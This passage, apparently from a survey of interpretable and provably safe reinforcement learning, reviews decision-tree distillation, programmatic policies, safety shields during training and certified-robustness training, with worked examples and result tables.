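5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the tree that performs best.

Step 2 comes from an earlier algorithm called DAGGER. A tree that makes small mistakes drifts into states the teacher never visits, so it needs examples of what to do there. VIPER adds the weighting in step 3. The weight of a state is

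V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

which is the reward the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and then following the teacher. Suppose a tree has room for one more split. The split could correct 100 states where a mistake costs 0.01 points each, or a single state where a mistake costs 100 points. If the agent visits all these states equally often, DAGGER favours the first option, because it corrects more mistakes, and VIPER favours the second. Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which one policy agrees with the teacher at all but one step and earns nothing, while another disagrees at all but one step and earns almost the maximum.

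VIPER was tested on four tasks. Three of them were toy Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play against a wall; cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole; and half-cheetah, in which a simulated robot runs.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
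| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No fixed limit |

DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER.

In the first three rows, both policies reached the maximum score, so the results cannot show whether a small tree loses anything. In half-cheetah, where a better policy can always score higher, the tree lost 4% even though it was large. The Pong tree also worked from a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, while its teacher had to use images.

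The proofs were fast, but each covered a limited property.

| Policy | Property proved | Main assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Small input changes do not alter the action, at five chosen states | None about the game | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Toy Pong, after a repair | The paddle never misses | The ball has a minimum vertical speed | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole | The pole stays up for ten steps | A linear model of the physics | 1.5 seconds |
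| Cart-pole, with a different tree | The system settles from any start in a small region | A polynomial model of the physics | 3.9 seconds |

For comparison, Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex to check the first property on a neural network that took the same inputs as the Pong tree. The checks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states, and the check for the fifth had not finished after an hour. They could not prove that the tree wins at Atari Pong, because they had no model of the game.

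The toy Pong tree had a perfect average score over 50 test games, but the checker found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding a node to the tree. Lengthening the paddle also worked, though that changes the task instead of the policy. The last property was stability. Neither the original cart-pole tree nor its teacher was stable, so they trained another tree with a new teacher that was given a model of the physics, and proved that tree stable in seconds.

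### A diagonal boundary

The loss from using a tree can come from the shape of its boxes. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y, each evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the best policy goes left if y is greater than x and right otherwise. The boundary between the two actions is a diagonal line, which a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate with a staircase.

A leaf that contains a piece of the diagonal of width w must also contain the w × w square around that piece. The best action is "left" in one half of the square and "right" in the other, but the leaf gives only one action, so it is wrong on an area of at least w²/2. The widths of all the pieces add up to 1. With L leaves, the total error is smallest when every piece has width 1/L, which gives

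L × (1/L)²/2 = 1/(2L).

| Share of states with the wrong action | Leaves needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

If the boundary depends on three numbers in this way, the number of leaves grows with the square of the precision. How much this approximation error reduces reward depends on the task. A wrong action near the boundary may hardly matter if both actions are almost equally good there.

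An oblique tree can test a weighted sum of features, so it needs only two leaves to represent a rule that depends on whether y − x is above 0. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) train a neural network directly and then translate it into an oblique tree, so they need no separate teacher. On several control problems, their policies were at least competitive with those from earlier program-search methods and often far better. The translation works because the network is linear within each pattern of active units. The number of patterns can double with each added unit, so the policies are short only when the network is small. Oblique tests are also harder to read because each can involve every feature.

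### Copying a teacher or training the tree directly

Distillation trains a simple policy, here a decision tree, to copy a complex one, called the teacher. It needs samples to train the teacher, and then more samples from states the tree visits, which the teacher labels. For Atari Pong, VIPER recorded 800 games (10 in each of 80 rounds) in addition to the teacher's training. As with NUDGE, a developer can skip training the teacher only if they already have a good network.

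Training a teacher policy first can still reduce the total number of samples needed. In cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues included the teacher's training runs when they compared VIPER with an older method that trains a tree directly. The older method scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs.

Copying can also select the wrong tree. Suppose the conference room in the ring example is free in 60% of runs, and a perfectly safe teacher takes the short route when the room is free and the long route when it is occupied. If the designer allows only trees that ignore the occupancy sensor, no tree can match the teacher in both cases. The tree that copies the teacher best always takes the short route, so it enters an occupied room in 40% of runs. VIPER's weighting does not prevent this, because it is based on lost reward, and the worst action at the start loses one point in either case. A checker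 would reject the copied tree, but a designer who only copies the teacher would not find the best safe tree, which always takes the long route.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that distilled trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well. *SPOT* (2025) calls this an imitation gap and recommends optimising the tree for reward instead. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) also warns that the best tree for a task may be very different from the one that best imitates a neural expert. Even where VIPER's trees perform well, they may be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

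SYMPOL, introduced by Marton and colleagues, trains the tree directly. Each question in the tree has a score for every feature and uses the feature with the highest score. All the tree's decisions are sharp when it chooses an action, but the algorithm treats each sharp step as a smooth curve when it computes gradients, so that the gradients are useful for adjusting the thresholds and scores. A neural network estimates the value of each state during training but is not part of the finished policy.

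Marton and colleagues trained every method for 1 million steps. The copied trees in the table come from a simplified version of VIPER and are up to eight questions deep. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, up to 500 steps | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
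| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 |
| LavaGap, a 7 × 7 grid with lava | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.799 |

The million steps for the copied trees went into the teacher, so SYMPOL used fewer samples in total as well as scoring higher on several tasks. Its trees were also smaller, with about 50 nodes on average in the control tasks, compared with 292. Training took almost the same time as training a neural network. (The step counts leave out tuning. Marton and colleagues ran 60 trials to choose the settings for SYMPOL and did the same for the neural network.)

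The full version of VIPER did no better than the simplified one on LunarLander and scored 480 on CartPole. Its perfect score in 2018 was on an easier version of CartPole, with 200 steps and less randomness.

The loss from using a tree varies widely between tasks. In MountainCar, a good rule is to accelerate left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive. That needs only one threshold, and the tree lost almost nothing. On the grid, which has features such as "lava ahead", SYMPOL beat the network, but in LunarLander it scored almost 300 points lower. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees may be a poor fit for tasks governed by physical relationships, which would fit the diagonal example. But they also tested "soft" trees, which can combine features in each split, and those scored only −124 on LunarLander. Splitting on one feature at a time therefore can't be the whole explanation,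 and training difficulties probably account for some of the gap.

Larger trees can reduce the loss. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves and found that trees performed about as well as their teachers in most environments. On LunarLander the tree did much better than its teacher, though that teacher was weak. On half-cheetah and Walker2D, another simulated robot, the trees did much worse than their teachers, probably because they had too few leaves. VIPER's half-cheetah tree, which came within 4% of its teacher, had about 4,900 leaves.

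A tree's size also affects how hard it is to verify. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts trees with about 1,800 leaves per agent at a depth of 15, and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A computer can easily check 1,800 leaves, but a property that depends on what two agents do together could require checking 3.2 million pairs of leaves, and with three agents there are almost 6 billion combinations.

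### Driving programs

Programs can express some behaviour more compactly than decision trees can. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, or PIRL (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), a designer writes a sketch, which is a grammar that defines the allowed programs. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers, standard devices that correct an error according to its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. One learned program aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is very close to the centre of the track.

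The search algorithm, NDPS, first trains a neural driver. It then looks for programs that imitate the driver, tries small changes to their structure, tunes their numbers and adds new situations that the programs encounter. It stops when the reward no longer improves. On an easy track, the program took 61.6 seconds per lap against 54.3 for the neural driver, and earned 3% less reward. On Aalborg, a harder track, it took 159 seconds against 110 and earned 23% less. Without the sketch, NDPS searched for twelve hours and found no program that could finish a lap of either track. Without the neural driver, it found one for the easy track, but that program took more than two minutes per lap.

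Verma and colleagues' next method, PROPEL, addresses the imitation gap by keeping the teacher close to what a program can express. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy h that adds a neural correction f to a program π:

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where λ is a small number. PROPEL alternates between two steps. In the update step, it holds the program fixed and trains the network to correct it in ways that increase reward. In the projection step, it searches for a new program that imitates the corrected policy. The final policy contains only the program. REVEL, a later system, uses a similar alternation but also requires a proof of safety for each program.

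Under simplifying assumptions, including a convex cost, the average shortfall after T rounds is at most on the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β,

where σ measures the noise in the gradient, β its bias, and ε the error in each projection. More rounds reduce only the 1/T term. The shortfall is also relative to the best program, so the bound leaves out approximation error.

The table gives median lap times in seconds on five tracks, followed by the share of 25 training runs that ended in a crash. "None" means most runs produced a policy that could not finish a lap.

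| Track | Hand-written controller | Neural network | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313, 0% | 79, 24% | 94, 4% | 78, 4% |
| E-Road | 323, 0% | 90, 28% | 119, 4% | 79, 4% |
| Aalborg | 244, 0% | 101, 40% | 147, 12% | 110, 16% |
| Ruudskogen | 340, 0% | None, 68% | 125, 16% | 119, 24% |
| Alpine-2 | 403, 0% | None, 92% | 257, 16% | 236, 36% |

On the three tracks that the network usually finished, the programs were 19% to 46% slower than the network. The trees were faster than the network on two of these tracks and 9% slower on the third.

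These results understate the efficiency lost to the restriction, because PROPEL started from the hand-written controller in the first column and the network started without one. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it failed on several tracks. A fairer baseline would let a network learn corrections to the same controller and keep them in the final policy.

A standard tool took 0.49 seconds to prove that one PROPEL program was smooth, meaning roughly that small changes in the sensor readings produce only small changes in the controls. Proving that the car stays on the track would have required a model of the car and the road. The earlier PIRL work also proved limits on steering and acceleration, but the simulator already imposed tighter ones.

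### Do programs transfer better?

A restricted policy that keeps working in new environments saves the samples needed for retraining. In the racing experiments, restricted policies seemed to do this. The neural drivers in the PIRL experiments crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the programs finished all four. PROPEL was tested on 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track. The programs usually finished the test track in ten of these pairings, and the networks in two.

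Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs could finish new tracks because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for speed and retrained the networks. Of the 13 networks that learned to finish the easier training track, 76% also finished one new track and 69% finished the other. All four that learned to finish Aalborg, the harder training track, also finished both of their new tracks. But 17 of the 30 networks never learned to finish a lap on the easier track, and lap times there rose from 54 to 77 seconds, slower than the program's 61.

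Rajabpour and colleagues found a different problem with the original comparison on Karel, a set of grid tasks. The programs received only the cells around the agent, while one of the networks received the whole grid. When they gave a simple network the local view plus its own last action and trained it on small grids, it got perfect scores on 100 × 100 grids in four of the five tasks. The programs did so in two. The programs' advantage had come from leaving out distracting inputs, which a designer can also do for a network.

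In a parking task, networks solved 86% of the training cases and programs solved 26%. With tighter parking spaces, networks solved 18% and programs 16%. Two of the 30 programs solved every test case, but none of the networks did. Which is better therefore depends on whether one wants a good average or a chance of finding one fully reliable policy. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* concludes that suitably trained networks can match or exceed programs on all three benchmarks.

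Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better when a task needs a data structure that networks struggle to learn. For a maze with few walls, a language model wrote a breadth-first search, which uses a queue to explore cells in order of distance. The program solved mazes of both sizes they tested, while a neural network with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1. The result comes from a single run, and the language model had very likely seen breadth-first search in its training data. The program also assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

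### Policies written by language models

Language models can now write and revise whole policies, which replaces much of the slow program search. *REFLEX* (2026) measures its budget in calls to a language model. In Acrobot, it found a successful program in every run, after a median of 12 or 13 calls. In LunarLander, 50 calls produced an average of 27 programs to test. These call counts are not comparable with SYMPOL's million steps because they leave out the environment steps used to test each program, the computation used by each call, and the knowledge the language model brings from its own training. *EliteTable* (2026), which also revises the source code of policies, states that it has no matched comparison with neural training.

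Programs written this way can also be adapted quickly. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), programs written for one grid task performed worse on variants with random layouts. A single revision restored success to 100% on all three variants, with no further steps in the environment. The revision relied on a readable model of the environment. If that model can also run as a simulator, a neural learner could retrain in it without real samples too.

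## Running proofs during training

Checking a decision tree after training does not prevent crashes during training, which on a physical robot matter as much as later ones. Another group of methods therefore keeps the agent within proven bounds from the start, usually with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions it cannot prove safe.

### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before training. They need a safety specification in temporal logic and an abstraction, a coarse model that lists what might happen after each action. The abstraction can leave out probabilities and rewards. The algorithm treats the task as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move:

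1. Mark every state that violates the specification as losing.
2. Mark a state as losing if every action there might lead to a losing state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no more states.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a losing state.

Step 2 makes the shield account for the later effects of an action. For example, suppose a 100-litre water tank must never overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds and lets in up to two litres per second, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

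A robot on a small grid illustrates the whole calculation. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. On ice, it may slide down one cell whichever move it tries. The specification is that it must never enter a pit.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | | |
| Row 2 | | Ice | | |
| Row 3 | Start | Pit | Pit | Goal |

Step 1 marks the two pits. Step 2 marks the ice at B2, because every action there might end in the pit below. Every other cell has at least one safe action, so the algorithm stops. The robot can act in eight remaining cells, which gives 32 combinations of cell and action. The shield removes five of them: right from A2 and A3, down from B1, and left and down from C2.

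### Faster learning and hidden routes

Suppose the robot starts by choosing actions at random, and it slides on 10% of its attempts to leave the ice. Without the shield, it reaches the goal in about 5% of runs, and it takes an average of 152 steps and 19 falls to get there for the first time. With the shield, it takes an average of 79 steps and no falls, so it needs roughly half as much experience before it receives any reward.

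The shield also lengthens the best route from five moves across the ice to seven along the top row, which is the shortest safe route. The specification causes this loss if the ice is real, but the shield causes it if the ice has melted since the designer wrote the model. More training cannot help in that case, because the shield never lets the robot try B2.

A more cautious model can make the task impossible. If the designer also marks B1 as icy, the robot might slide from B1 to B2, so step 2 marks B1 as losing too. The shield then confines the robot to column A, where it never falls but can't reach the goal. If the model instead omits real ice on C2, the shield lets the robot walk onto C2 and slide into a pit.

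Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if a violation is possible under the abstraction. In their experiments, computing each shield took two seconds or less. On two grids with walls, bombs or a moving opponent, the shielded agents had no violations and tended to learn faster. Part of the speedup came from extra updates. The agent could submit a ranking of three actions, the shield executed the first safe one, and the agent updated its estimates for up to four actions after a single step.

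Shielding did not always lead to the best policy. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest path, and the other shielded agents settled on longer routes. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield that enforced rules about surfacing prevented violations without changing the learning curve. A simulated car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

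### When the agent cannot see the whole state

A robot often has to act without knowing exactly where it is. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) handle this with a shield that tracks every state the robot might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. The designer has to supply the possible transitions between states but not their probabilities.

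Tests of the method used six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states, and computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds. The table shows average results across the six tasks for REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, trained for 5,000 episodes. Each episode can contain at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
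| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shielded agents usually learned faster as well. In a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47, so the unshielded agent rarely received a reward to learn from.

Carr and colleagues also tested whether the speedup came only from the information in the model. In the maze, they gave an unshielded agent the list of possible states and the set of actions the shield would allow, but left it free to ignore them. A shielded agent that saw only the raw observations still did much better. This comparison is fairer than most because both agents had the designer's knowledge in some form. The unshielded agent still had to learn to follow the advice, which takes samples.

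Two of the tasks show the limits of shielding. In one, the agent has to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. The shield barely improved the reward because it seldom blocked anything useful and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely. In the other, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover often reached the goal by taking a risk, while the shielded one turned back to refuel and ran out of time. This loss shrank as episodes got longer.

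The fading experiment suggests a way to use a shield that is too cautious. The agent first trains with the shield, which then intervenes less and less often. The agent keeps most of what it has learned but loses the guarantee, so a developer who needs one would have to verify the final network separately.

### Shields that use probabilities

An ordinary shield needs definite facts, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, but real sensors give only probabilities. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probabilities directly. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the shielded policy is

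π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) π(a|s) / P(safe|s),

where P(safe|s) is the average safety of the actions the policy would choose. Suppose the ring robot is equally likely to take the short or the long route, and its sensor gives an 80% chance that the conference room is occupied. The short route is then safe with probability 0.2 and the long route with probability 1, which averages 0.6. The shield lowers the probability of the short route from 50% to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. The risk of walking into a meeting falls from 40% to 13%, but not to zero.

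The formula is smooth, so gradient descent can train the policy through the shield. With an ordinary shield, the agent often updates its policy as if it had chosen the replacement action itself, so it can settle on a poor policy. Yang and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect.

Every agent trained for 600,000 steps on two grid games and a car-racing task. The table compares the paper's method with unshielded PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and with a shield that treats each action as either safe or unsafe.

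| Compared with | Violations, perfect sensors | Return, perfect sensors | Violations, noisy sensors | Return, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.2% lower | 0.5% higher | 51.3% lower | 4.5% higher |
| Yes-or-no shield | 25.7% lower | 4.8% higher | 24.5% lower | 6.5% higher |

The second row is the better test, because both shields used the same sensors and safety rules, while PPO had neither. In car racing, the yes-or-no shield led to 18% more violations than PPO, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass next to the car but did not account for the car's inertia, so the shield approved actions that carried it off the track.

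A shield that looks further ahead can prevent more violations, but the computation grows quickly with the number of steps it considers. Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off in a game with moving ghosts. Their program compiles the safety rules into a circuit once, then evaluates the circuit during training.

| Steps ahead | Size of circuit | Compilation | Evaluation | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
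| 1 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s | – | – |

If each of the 600,000 steps needed its own evaluation, looking four steps ahead would take about 190 days. The designer also has to describe future transitions in the safety rules, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that doing this exactly may be cumbersome.

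### REVEL

A shield computed once, before training, may be unnecessarily cautious for the policy the agent ends up with. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, improve the shield as the agent learns. Their system, REVEL, builds on PROPEL's alternation between networks and programs. Its policy has three parts: a neural network f, a simple shield g, and a set of states φ that g provably never leaves. In state s, the policy is

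h(s) = f(s) if every state that f(s) might lead to is in φ, and g(s) otherwise.

For example, suppose a cart starts somewhere in the first 9 metres of a track that ends in a wall at 10 metres. Each move may be up to 0.1 metres too long or too short. The shield always moves the cart halfway to the 9-metre mark. From 9.2 metres, this takes it back to 9.1, or to 9.2 with the largest error, so the shield never moves the cart past 9.2 metres. The set φ therefore contains the positions up to 9.2 metres. If the network proposes moving 0.3 metres forward from 9 metres, the cart might reach 9.4, so the shield acts instead.

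REVEL repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current shield, and combine the two with φ in the formula above.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by reinforcement learning. The shield and φ stay the same, so the proof still holds.
3. **Project.** Search for a new shield that imitates the improved policy and that the verifier can prove safe.

In the example, the new shield might aim for 9.4 metres. The same calculation then gives a limit of 9.6, so the network can make the move that the old shield blocked.

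The verifier only has to analyse the shield, which divides the states into regions and applies a linear rule in each. Anderson and colleagues report that the best available tools could not verify any of the networks from their tasks within half an hour.

REVEL was tested on ten control tasks against DDPG, a standard algorithm given an added penalty for violations, and CPO, an algorithm designed to limit violations. Over the same number of training episodes, REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks. It did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. The table gives training times for five of the tasks and the average number of violations per run for DDPG and CPO. REVEL's proofs rule out violations as long as its model of the environment is correct.

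| Task | REVEL: training networks | REVEL: updating shields | DDPG: violations | CPO: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1,097 s | 56 s | 4 | 673 |
| Pendulum | 1,292 s | 113 s | 92 | 9,906 |
| Mountain car | 1,900 s | 5,315 s | 0 | 4 |
| Car racing | 4,361 s | 15,892 s | 4,956 | 22 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 935 s | 25,514 s | 107 | 0 |

Over all ten tasks, updating the shields took 6.5 times as long as training the networks, but REVEL usually lost little or no performance. In theory, performance could suffer when the shield acts, because the network learns nothing useful from that step. The bound on REVEL's shortfall therefore gets worse the more often the shield intervenes.

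REVEL also needs a lot of knowledge supplied in advance. Anderson and colleagues wrote the first shield for each task by hand, along with a worst-case model of the physics that sets upper and lower limits on every curve. DDPG and CPO started without either.

### Learning the model as well

Nobody can write such a model in advance for an unfamiliar environment. VELM, which Wang and Zhu present in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, learns one from the agent's experience by searching for short formulas, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines, that predict the next state. For a cart that balances a pole, it found that the cart's position increases by 0.02 times its speed at each step.

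The formulas are not exact, so VELM finds their largest error ε on the recorded data. The verifier assumes that an error of up to ε can occur at any step. VELM trains a neural policy inside the learned model and approximates it with a separate linear rule for each time step, choosing rules that the verifier can prove safe. If the neural policy proposes an action that might take the system outside the region proven safe, the linear rule replaces it. The agent then collects more real data, and the cycle repeats.

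Wang and Zhu report far fewer violations than earlier safe-learning methods, with no loss in reward, but their method does not eliminate violations. The agent has no shield in the first round because it has no data to learn a model from. In later rounds, the real error may exceed ε. Suppose VELM has recorded 10,000 transitions and the next 1,000 come from the same distribution. The chance that at least one of the new transitions has a larger error than any recorded so far is 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. The true risk is probably higher, since VELM fitted the formulas to the recorded data and the policy keeps changing. The proof does not cover these larger errors, though they do not always cause accidents.

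*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that finding suitable formulas may be infeasible in very random or large environments. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) instead use a neural network as the model and verify the controller against it. To make verification tractable, they first train the controller to be safe for a few steps, then gradually lengthen the period. They also reuse results from earlier verification runs and train several controllers for different starting states. On five control problems, they proved safety over periods up to ten times as long as earlier methods could handle, while keeping the reward high.

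### Correcting the policy instead of blocking it

A verifier can also help train the policy. When a proof fails, many verifiers return a counterexample, a state in which the policy violates the specification. Counterexample-guided training adds such states to the training data, or penalises the policy for its choices there, and then runs the verifier again. If the final proof succeeds, the policy needs no shield after training. But until then the agent can violate the specification, and fixing one counterexample may create another.

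Running proofs during training adds verification time to every round. *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, a 2024 paper, uses a verifier's results to adjust the reward during training, and reports that ordinary algorithms took less total time to train. In one comparison, the ordinary algorithm's final policies had an average reward of −147, while five ways of adjusting the reward gave averages between −154 and −145. The standard deviations were between 7 and 11, so there was no clear loss or gain in reward.

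The violation value is the share of a chosen set of states in which the policy would break a safety property. It measures how common violations are, which a single counterexample cannot do. Suppose a robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is less than a metre away. If its policy would do so in 3% of such states, its violation value is 0.03. When this value is used as a penalty, the agent is penalised for unsafe actions it would take in states near those it has visited, whereas a penalty for collisions gives no information until the robot hits something.

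Computing the violation value exactly requires analysing the network over the whole set, so sampling takes much less computation. A sampled estimate may be accurate enough for a training signal, although it is not a proof.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) trained a simulated surgical robot with and without safety requirements, then used a verifier to measure how often each finished policy violated them. The violation rate was 3.07% for the policy trained with the requirements and 27% for the one trained without them. The safer policy earned less reward for the first 400 rounds of training, so the requirements slowed learning in this case.

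### A direct comparison

These methods are hard to compare across papers because the tasks and models differ. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested three ways of enforcing safety using the same set of states proven safe. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, projection swaps it for the closest safe one, and masking offers the agent only safe actions. They combined these with five learning algorithms and repeated each test ten times, training for 60,000 steps on a pendulum and 200,000 on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane.

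None of the protected agents violated the specification, while the unprotected ones violated it on both tasks, even after their learning had converged. The protected agents also earned more reward at the start and converged at a similar speed or faster. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of actions speeds up exploration, though an unprotected agent may sometimes learn more about the environment by trying unsafe actions.

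On the quadrotor, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. Projection was also awkward to use because small numerical errors could prevent the program from finding a safe action. Penalizing the agent whenever the safety check changed its action improved the results further. With that penalty, replacement and projection both outperformed the average unprotected agent. On these tasks, the safety guarantee did not require more training samples or reduce final reward.

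These tasks are small, however, with two state variables for the pendulum and six for the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues note that one exact method for finding safe states becomes infeasible beyond about four variables. Other methods scale better but use more conservative approximations of the safe states, so they may block a larger number of useful actions. The quadrotor tests also used a simplified linear model with limited disturbances, and the learning curves do not include the work of building such a model.

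Every guarantee in this section requires a model of the environment that includes every event that can happen. The model may also include events that never happen, but this risks blocking good actions. The sensors must also be accurate to within the assumed limits. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the algorithm counts the safety game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on.

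## Neural networks built for proof, and the effect of scale

Most systems that use shields leave the neural network itself unverified, and researchers have measured the efficiency lost to structure mostly on small tasks. Larger systems can be studied through certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can prove a property of it, usually that small changes to the input do not change its answer. Most experiments use image classifiers, with millions of parameters and occasionally billions.

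The specification requires the network to give the same answer for every version of an image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a limit, ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves this property.

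*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that being robust and being provably robust are independent. A network can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and a simple linear classifier may be easy to fool even though it is easy to analyse. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, so if the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for all nearby images.

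### An interval through two neurons

The simplest way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Suppose a network has one input x, two neurons and a score y:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The network outputs "yes" if y is above 0. The input x starts at 0 and may change by up to 1, so it lies between −1 and 1.

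1. x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. x lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible score is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Since the interval includes negative scores, IBP cannot prove that the answer is always "yes", even though y stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The bound is loose because step 3 combines h₁ = 0, which happens only at x = −1, with h₂ = 1, which happens only at x = 1. IBP does not account for both neurons receiving the same input, and in deep networks such errors compound from layer to layer.

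A verifier can fix this by splitting the range at x = 0, where the second neuron switches on. The lower bound is then 0.5 on each half, so the proof succeeds but takes twice the computation. Verifiers for real networks split repeatedly, a method called branch and bound.

Training can also fix it by changing the network's weights. If the weight on h₂ falls from 1 to 0.4, the lowest score becomes 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and IBP succeeds at once. But the network now computes a different function, even though the original network was already robust. Certified training loses accuracy in this way when it moves a network away from functions that are correct but hard to bound.

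IBP training computes the error at the worst point of the final interval and reduces it by gradient descent. This overestimates the true worst case. Adversarial training, the usual method when nobody needs a proof, searches for a damaging change to each image and trains on the result. It underestimates the worst case, because the search may miss something worse. Recent methods combine the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

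(1 − τ) × adversarial error + τ × IBP error,

where τ sets how strongly the network has to suit the verifier.

Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks than training with loose ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the smoothness of the loose bounds, which suits gradient descent.

### Accuracy and training cost

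Published comparisons of these methods used different training schedules and verifiers. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, put the main methods into one library, corrected errors in earlier code, tuned each method and tested them all on the same seven-layer network. Together, these changes raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 52.9% to 56.0% at a limit of 2/255. Some of the progress reported for newer methods came from comparing them with older methods that were performing below their best.

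*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) builds on this library. Its method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher adversarially and then trains a provable network to imitate it. The table gives percentages for ordinary training, for the CTBENCH method with the highest certified accuracy, and for AD-CERT. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains photographs from more classes.

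| Images and limit | Ordinary training: accuracy | CTBENCH: accuracy | CTBENCH: certified | AD-CERT: accuracy | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
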